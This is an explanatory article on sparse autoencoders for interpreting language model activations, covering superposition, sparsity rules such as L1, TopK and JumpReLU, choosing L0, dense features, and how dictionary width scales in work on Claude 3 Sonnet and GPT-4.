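# Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models: Feature Quality, Scaling and Validation

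## What sparse autoencoders do and what "monosemantic" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each list of those numbers as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list it learned in training. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so that the active directions would show what the model is representing at a given moment. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, have worked on the method intensively since 2023 and still disagree about how much the learned directions reveal.

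### Activations, layers and sites

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each stage of its computation, it produces a vector for every token. This vector, called an activation, is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long. You can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that passes through the whole stack. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then works on each token separately using simple units called neurons. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes this stream as the bottleneck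 through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any single attention or MLP output is typically a small fraction of it.

Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, covering three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP output is added. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the same three sites in the Gemma 3 models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) extended SAEs to attention outputs after others had applied them to MLP layers and the residual stream. An ordinary SAE is trained on one site in one layer, so a full account of a model needs many SAEs.

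### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

SAEs are needed because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though some come close to representing one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing that it is active. The residual stream has no neurons to inspect, because nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate more meaningful than any other direction.

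The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, concepts with overlapping directions look slightly present too. This does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time, because overlapping concepts are then seldom present together.

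Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. So superposition can arise in training, though Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two perpendicular concept directions at 45 degrees to the neurons make both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions do not overlap.

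Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single concept. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a neuron can only be on or off, and four concepts never occur together and each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to look for directions in a model that had already been trained.

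### Learning a dictionary

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, each with its own strength. Finding that list from examples is a known mathematical problem called dictionary learning. There are more unknown strengths than numbers in the activation, so the problem is solvable only because nearly all the strengths are zero. Solving it exactly is still computationally intractable in general, and an SAE approximates the solution with little computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to stronger methods because SAEs scale to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method could extract structure from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

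An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ sets low values to zero. In the early SAEs it was the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, normally scaled to length 1. The number of columns is the dictionary's width, usually many times the number of entries in x. Some papers call the learned units latents rather than features, to distinguish them from the underlying features that the model is supposed to contain.

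Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second, S(f), is a penalty that grows with the number of active features or the strength of their activation, and λ sets its weight. Early SAEs used the sum of the feature activations, known as the L1 penalty, while later designs enforce sparsity differently. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without such a term an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything, while too heavy a penalty loses information. Neither term refers to human concepts or to what the language model later does with x, so if the features turn out to be meaningful, that is a by-product of sparsity.

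### A worked example

Take a space of two dimensions and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), for French text

d₂ = (0, 1), for questions

d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), for computer code

A token in a French question has the activation x = 3d₁ + 4d₂ = (3, 4). The encoder's rows are the three directions, each feature has an offset of −1, and the decoder has no offset. Multiplying x by the three directions gives 3, 4 and −5. The offset lowers these to 2, 3 and −6, and the ReLU sets the last to zero, so the feature activations are (2, 3, 0). The decoder returns 2d₁ + 3d₂ = (2, 3), which is 1 less than x in each coordinate, so the squared error is 2.

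A second token, in a piece of code, has x = 5d₃ = (−3, −4). The same steps give feature activations of (0, 0, 4), a reconstruction of (−2.4, −3.2) and a squared error of 1.

One standard measure, L0, is the average number of active features per token, which here is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. Another, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is the SAE's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the mean activation. The mean activation of these two tokens is (0, 0), and guessing it gives a squared error of 25 for each token. The FVU is therefore (2 + 1) / (25 + 25) = 0.06, so the SAE explains 94% of the variance.

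The L1 penalty leads training to use the offset of −1, even though both reconstructions would be perfect without the offset. With λ = 2, exact feature activations of 3 and 4 give a loss of 0 + 2 × 7 = 14 on the first token, while the understated values of 2 and 3 give a lower loss of 2 + 2 × 5 = 12.

Recovery in this example depends on the concepts being rare enough that they seldom occur together. If a token were French, a question and code all at once, at strengths 3, 4 and 5, the three directions would cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could tell that token from one with nothing active. Shi and colleagues give a symmetrical version with three directions 120 degrees apart, where recovery is exact when one concept is present and impossible when all three are equally present.

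### Towards Monosemanticity

The best-known early test on a language model is by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, recorded 8 billion activations of those neurons, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 features. One of them scored features and neurons, without knowing which was which, on how well a single explanation fitted each at different strengths of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant having no hypothesis at all. Replacing the neurons' activations with this SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest SAE kept 94.5%. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, they got many features for single tokens and could make little sense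 of the rest. This suggests that the richer features in the original model reflect something it had learned and not just statistics of the text.

The model was very weak, and the human scoring covered only 162 features and neurons. Another 168 features that never fired and 292 that almost never did were excluded beforehand. Still, the gap between features and neurons was large, and a separate test with the language model Claude as the judge found a difference in the same direction. At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than the units from comparable methods.

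### Three meanings of feature quality

People who call an SAE good can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that it reconstructs faithfully, which FVU measures directly. Another measure is how much worse the model's predictions become when x̂ replaces x. The two measures can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU at all three sites, but using reconstructions of the residual stream consistently harmed predictions more, probably because every later layer depends on that stream.

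They may instead mean that each feature is monosemantic, responding to only one concept. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines this as a feature's values corresponding to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition combines two requirements that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) treats separately. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. Both are matters of degree. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest. The feature also misses some Arabic text. In random samples, it did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different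 feature fired instead. Most people would still call the feature monosemantic, but that depends on how much specificity and sensitivity they require.

Finally, they may mean that the features match the ones the model itself uses. Most of the ambitious plans for SAEs need this, and it does not follow from the other two meanings. For the French question at (3, 4), a different dictionary might have a single "French question" direction, (0.6, 0.8). That feature alone would reconstruct the activation with a squared error of 1 and a total loss of 9 instead of 12. The reconstruction is better, the code is sparser and the feature is easy to describe. But if the later layers treat French and questions separately, the feature does not match the ones the model uses, and we cannot tell this from the activation alone.

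Experiments on the model help to some extent. When Bricken and colleagues held the Arabic feature at a high value while the model generated text, the output fitted their interpretation, so the direction does affect the output. But increasing the activation along a merged "French question" direction would presumably make the output both more French and more like a question, so the merged feature would pass the same test. Shi and colleagues therefore treat identifying a direction and showing its causal effect as separate claims that need separate evidence.

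Validating SAEs is hard mainly because nobody has a list of a real language model's underlying features to check whether a dictionary matches them. Researchers haven't even settled what would belong on such a list. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and leaned towards a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, while admitting that this is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working, found none they trusted, and relied instead on a mixture of measurements and reading examples by hand. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, either for a whole SAE or for its features.

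## How the sparsity rule shapes what is learned

The loss given earlier did not specify the sparsity term S(f). Since 2023, researchers have used several forms of it, usually to fix a fault in the previous one. The choice controls how many features fire on a token and affects which directions the SAE learns.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but SAEs learn by gradient descent, which needs a loss with a usable slope. That number has no such slope because it changes in whole steps. The L1 penalty has one, but it penalizes a feature's strength as well as its presence.

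Take a single feature whose correct strength is x, and let a be the strength that the SAE gives it. With the decoder fixed, training minimises

(a − x)² + λa

The slope of this expression is 2(a − x) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. If x = 2 and λ = 0.5, the best value of a is 1.75, although a = 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Every active feature is reduced by the same λ/2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. In the earlier French question, the two features each lost 1 because λ was 2.

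Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this constant loss in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and concluded, from SAEs on every layer of the small model Pythia-70m, that it was a significant problem in practice. Most later papers call it shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a direct test that keeps the features an SAE selected for each activation and re-fits only their strengths. For an L1 SAE, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. For an SAE trained without a penalty on strength, re-fitting still helped a little, but the average strength did not change.

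Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether scaling the features back up is enough. On a one-layer model, they froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but improved the SAE only a small fraction as much as switching to their gated design did, so the L1 penalty had apparently led to worse directions too. This is consistent with the 91% figure, which came from re-fitting every activation separately. That allows far more freedom than one fixed correction per feature, and it doesn't measure what a better dictionary would have achieved.

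The Gated SAE splits the encoder into one part that selects which features are active and another that estimates their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. At many sites, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for the same fidelity, though each training step takes up to 50% more computation. In a blind comparison of 342 features from both types, human raters slightly preferred the Gated features, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06).

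### Fixing the number of features: TopK and BatchTopK

A more direct fix is to drop the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour et al. (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an encoder that keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the feature activations, and researchers can set L0 directly through k instead of searching for the λ that produces it. These TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the gap grew with scale. However, they need other measures against dead features, such as an auxiliary loss.

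TopK has a different fault in that it gives every token exactly k features, although a comma in a list presumably needs fewer than a technical term in a legal argument. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) set the budget for the whole batch instead. With B tokens in a batch, the SAE keeps the B × k largest values across all of them, so some tokens get more than k features and others get fewer. This improved reconstruction at the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly but inferred it from the method's similarity to TopK.

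During training, a token's features depend on which other tokens are in its batch. This would be awkward when the autoencoder is in use, so a single fixed cut-off replaces the ranking after training (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a review of the field). The cut-off is the same for every feature in the dictionary.

### Learned thresholds: JumpReLU

One cut-off for all features works poorly if some are noisier than others. Because directions overlap, the encoder often computes a small positive value for a feature whose concept is absent. A ReLU SAE can remove these values only by lowering the feature's offset, which also weakens the feature when its concept is present. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead gave each feature its own learned threshold θ. Their JumpReLU function sets values below θ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

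The table below applies the four rules to the same made-up encoder values for three features on two tokens. The L1 row assumes perpendicular directions.

| Rule | Token A: (5, 3, 1) | Token B: (2, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (5, 3, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (5, 3, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, θ = (2.5, 1, 0.1) | (5, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0.2) |

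If the first feature is noisy and the third is weak but reliable, only JumpReLU can drop the 2 and keep the 0.2.

With thresholds in place, JumpReLU SAEs can pay for the number of active features itself:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

In the one-feature case, keeping the feature now adds λ to the loss, while dropping it adds x². The SAE should therefore keep the feature at full strength whenever x² exceeds λ. With λ = 0.5, the threshold for x is about 0.71, and a feature of strength 2 stays at 2.

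The difficulty is learning θ. If you raise a threshold by a tiny amount, nothing changes on almost any token, so the slope is zero. The average loss over all tokens does change, because a few tokens have values right at the threshold and lose the feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the slope of this average is

(C − λ) · p(θ)

where C is the average reconstruction cost of losing the feature at the threshold, and p(θ) measures how often values fall there. When C is larger than λ, training lowers the threshold, and when C is smaller, training raises it. To estimate this slope they used a straight-through estimator, a standard trick that leaves the step function alone when computing the output but substitutes a made-up slope when computing gradients. Here the substitute is non-zero only in a narrow window around θ. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that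 is too wide makes it biased. All the other weights learn from the reconstruction error alone.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in three layers. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Five human raters judged 405 features and found the three designs similarly interpretable. The researchers called the result a mild improvement. Part of the gain seems to come from the penalty, not just the threshold. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of them recalled that returning to an L1 penalty gave a worse trade-off.

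The original training method can also be hard to use. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by a practitioner, describes runs in which L0 barely fell during the first billion tokens and raising λ seemed to have no effect, and it recommends a later method from Anthropic.

### The added penalties in Gemma Scope 2

With a penalty proportional to the number of active features, researchers must still try several values of λ to reach the L0 they want. For the Gemma 3 SAEs, McDougall and colleagues used a quadratic penalty around a target L*:

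penalty = λ · (1 / 2L*) · (L0 − L*)²

L0 is the number of active features on the token. The slope is λ(L0 − L*)/L*, which is zero at the target and λ at twice the target, where it matches the slope of the ordinary penalty. Below the target the slope is negative, so training adds features. The paper describes this match at twice the target, but its printed formula has 2/L* in place of 1/(2L*). That would make the slope there 4λ, so the printed coefficient is probably a mistake.

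A second penalty discourages features that fire very often. A feature's frequency is the share of tokens in a batch on which it is active, so the estimator that trains the thresholds can also supply a gradient for frequency. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The target and this penalty both give the trainer more control over the dictionary, but it is less clear whether the trainer knows which target to set or how to treat frequent features.

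### Choosing the target L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns wrong features. Nearly all the comparisons above are based on which rule has the better curve of reconstruction against L0, which treats L0 as a preference about how much fidelity to give up for sparsity.

An example with French text and questions shows why. Suppose both concepts have strength 1 when present, half of all questions are in French, and the SAE may use only one feature per token. In (French, question) coordinates, the correct question direction, (0, 1), leaves a squared error of 1 on French questions and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.5. A mixed direction, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs French questions perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 on the others, for an average of 0.25. The mixed direction has the lower error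 because the SAE can't use separate French and question features on the same token.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with synthetic activations whose underlying features they knew. One test used five features, with two active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, and training added a component of the first feature to each of the other four directions. When they made the first feature tend not to occur with the others, the added component was negative. In a language model, a feature for French poetry would similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

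A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low damaged every feature. Setting it too high also produced mixed features, but many correct ones survived. SAEs that started with a high L0 and moved down to 11 ended up with the correct features, while those that started low and moved up kept many wrong ones.

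These results weaken the case for each of the newer rules, because a better curve at low L0 may partly reflect more mixing. They don't overturn it, because the newer rules do remove shrinkage, which is a real fault.

The right L0 is harder to determine for a language model, because nobody knows the underlying features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, which should be higher when features contain pieces of one another. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from a few features. Public SAEs commonly have an L0 below 100.

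The evidence that very low L0 values are harmful is fairly strong, because two quite different measures support it. The evidence for 200 in particular is weaker. In one Gemma layer the overlap is nearly flat over a wide range above the bend, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure for ruling out bad values, not for finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since some features seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs held up better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold.

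In the synthetic tests, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe also stayed near the correct L0 over a wide range of λ. A penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target would presumably lose this advantage. McDougall and colleagues chose targets between 10 and 150 for the SAEs they released. They found that higher targets improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores, so those scores are little help in choosing a target.

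### Features that fire very often

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both contain some "dense" features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, even though SAEs are supposed to find rare concepts. Gated SAEs have fewer. In the JumpReLU dictionaries that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, at most 0.06% of features were dense, or about 80 out of 131,000. But 80 dense features would account for at least 8 of the active features on an average token, and they tend to be hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that the usual interpretability score doesn't reflect this problem, because it is an average over randomly chosen features, which almost never include a dense one.

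*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposed a penalty on dense features, which activate on a large share of tokens. The penalty is sensible if these features are a by-product of training, but a reader of the paper objected that they might describe something the model does represent on most tokens. Breaking them into rarer features could then raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

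Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from random noise in training, using a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found the dense features of a trained SAE, removed those features' directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Longer training did not reduce them. So something in the activations produces dense features, and random noise in training is not a good explanation.

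Many SAE features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores designs in which a single feature's activation can be positive or negative.

Some of these quantities have a clear role. Sun and colleagues found dense features that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. That distance is always relevant to what comes next. In the late layer, 21 dense features raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair of features tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing that pair's direction made the model's predictions more confident.

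Other dense features are useful to the model without being monosemantic. Sun and colleagues increased the activation of certain pairs of these features while the model continued a text, then asked a language model which feature in the pair the continuation resembled. This judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These features seem to mark whatever the current text is about, so no fixed description would fit them.

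The paper's title overstates its results. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. The removal test also concerns the space the dense features span together, and many different sets of directions span that same space. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier version of the work, found that this space stays much the same across seeds but the individual features do not.

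Even so, the evidence is enough to question whether a lack of dense features indicates a good SAE. If a model represents sentence position at every token, an SAE trained with a strict penalty on frequently active features must either split that signal among many rarer features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

### Training on the model's predictions

All the rules so far measure reconstruction quality by squared error, which weights errors in every direction equally, even if later layers rely on some directions more than others. In 2024, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training, which adds a second term to the loss. To compute it, they insert the reconstruction x̂ into the language model, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's predictions change. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions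 are identical.

This is expensive, because every training step has to run the language model with and without the SAE and then send gradients back through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, puts the total at about four times the computation of ordinary training, and more if several SAEs could otherwise have shared the same stored activations. Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and add the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens:

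loss = ½ · (squared error + α · KL), where α = squared error / KL

The program recomputes α for each batch so that the two terms always carry equal weight. This short stage cut the increase in the model's prediction loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels in about half the time, but did worse at the sparsest level, with 20 active features. McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their SAEs using a version with an adjustable weight on the KL term.

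The gain matters most for circuit analysis, in which researchers trace an output back to the features that produced it. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct enters that analysis as an unexplained error term, which is often one of the most important contributors to the output. But the correction seems to remove one common error more than it finds better features. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit from a very small adjustment to the SAE's weights, and combining several methods of adjustment added little.

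Training on predictions also carries the risk that an SAE may preserve them through computations that the original model does not use, because later layers can produce the same output from different activations. Keeping the squared error in the loss limits this risk but does not rule it out. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at probing and at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and some of their results moved in the opposite direction.

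SAEs that Karvonen trained end-to-end from the start did clearly worse on several of these tests, although they preserved predictions about as well. Karvonen suggests that data order may be the cause, since end-to-end training has to process tokens in sequence while ordinary training shuffles them. Fine-tuning with batches 16 times larger, which should have reduced that problem, made little difference. Alternatively, end-to-end features may be closer to what the model uses, while tidier features may score better on the tests. Prediction loss can't show which explanation is right, because it is about the same for both kinds of SAE.

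## How large a dictionary must be

Researchers choose the width of a dictionary, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is separate from the unknown number of underlying features in the model. A dictionary that is too narrow has too few features to cover rare concepts. A wider one takes more compute to train, and many of its extra features may never fire, or may only divide existing concepts into finer ones. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a dictionary of more than ten million features on one of their own commercial models, and much of the later work on width builds on those two projects.

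### Claude 3 Sonnet at three widths

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

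The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. To find the best balance, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of the two and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of computation. That loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of computation cut it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run.

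This procedure finds the lowest training loss, which Templeton and colleagues treated as an imperfect stand-in for interpretable features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI objected in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that comparing losses across widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily. An infinitely wide dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct each one perfectly with one active feature but reveal no structure.

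### Rare concepts

To check whether a concept had its own feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

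The researchers then compared chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across the four groups, slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

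| Features | Dead | Live | Concept frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

This pattern has a plausible explanation. If each concept needs one feature, an SAE lowers its loss most by covering the most common concepts first. In many kinds of text data, the nth most common item has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, which is known as Zipf's law. If concepts follow this law too, a dictionary with N live features would cover concepts with frequencies down to around 1/N. Templeton and colleagues offered the link to Zipf's law only as speculation.

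Take a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about ten million live features before it is likely to have one for that concept. The training data must grow too. If the SAE has to see the concept a thousand times to learn it, it needs

10,000,000 × 1,000 = 10 billion tokens.

Learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features and, if the concept must occur a thousand times in the training data, a trillion tokens. The thousand is only an illustration, but for any fixed number of occurrences, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

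The test would wrongly count a concept as missing if its feature ranked sixth or if the written description was too broad. Sonnet and the SAE were trained on very similar text, so a rare concept may lack a feature because the SAE seldom saw it or because Sonnet represents it poorly. The SAE can also represent a concept without a dedicated feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

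Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured more directly how much data SAEs need. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the number of training tokens fixed while varying how many of the activations were distinct. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 16,000 features came close to its best reconstruction with 20 million distinct activations, repeated 64 times. Each doubling of width doubled the number needed, up to 160 million for 128,000 features, or about 1,200 distinct activations per feature at every width they tried. The variance explained rose by less with each doubling, from 65.3% at the smallest width to 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0%.

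These amounts are enough for good average reconstruction, but average reconstruction depends mainly on common concepts. If tokens were independent, a concept with frequency p would be absent from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. In 20 million tokens, a one-in-ten-million concept appears twice on average and has a 14% chance of not appearing. Repeating the sample 64 times adds no new examples of the concept. A dictionary meant for rare concepts may therefore need far more distinct data than good average reconstruction requires.

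### Sixteen million features on GPT-4

OpenAI's TopK dictionary had 16 million features. Gao and colleagues trained it on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. A concept that occurs once per ten million tokens would appear about 4,000 times in that much text.

They also trained a series of smaller SAEs until the loss stopped improving, and fitted one formula for the error at any width n and any number of active features k. With k = 32, their published coefficients give

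FVU ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks by about 11% each time the width doubles, while the second does not depend on width. The formula gives an FVU of about 0.36 at 1 million features and about 0.30 at 16 million. Reaching 0.25 would take more than a billion features, and no width would bring the error below 0.20. Widening helps more with k = 128, where the exponent is 0.22 and the floor is about 0.18. These predictions are for fully trained SAEs. OpenAI lacked the resources to train the 16-million-feature SAE that far, so its measured error is not comparable with them.

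Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach a given error, and widening the dictionary reduced the error more slowly in larger models. The number of tokens needed to fully train an SAE grew as about n^0.65, where n is the dictionary width, so doubling the width took about 57% more tokens. Gao and colleagues noted that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each feature would eventually have almost no training examples. The proportional growth that Koriagin and colleagues found is easier to reconcile with the frequency argument, though they counted distinct activations rather than total training tokens.

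When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, where 0% is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. The 10% figure is more informative, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability, because a tenfold difference in computation corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss.

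Wider dictionaries also tended to do better on Gao and colleagues' other tests, such as whether a single feature could detect a known property of the text. But the team wrote that many GPT-4 features were not yet adequately monosemantic when judged by random examples instead of the strongest ones.

The public collections that followed have mostly had narrower dictionaries than either project's and covered more layers. Gemma Scope has residual-stream SAEs in two widths at every layer, one of 16,000 features and the other of either 65,000 or 128,000, but has SAEs with about a million features at only a few layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs with 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer of seven models. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) also covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

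### Keeping features alive

A feature that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training gives it no signal to revive it. When Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2 million features on the small model GPT-2 without any remedy, up to 90% of the features stopped firing. They found two changes that prevented most of these failures.

The first change is to start each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that the feature initially responds to the direction it writes. The second is an auxiliary loss. The program flags features that have not fired for about 10 million tokens. On each token, it takes the flagged features with the highest encoder values, typically 512, and trains them to reconstruct the error left by the rest of the SAE. This loss has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to training compute. With both changes,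 only 7% of the 16 million features were dead, leaving more than 15 million live features, compared with only 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as wide.

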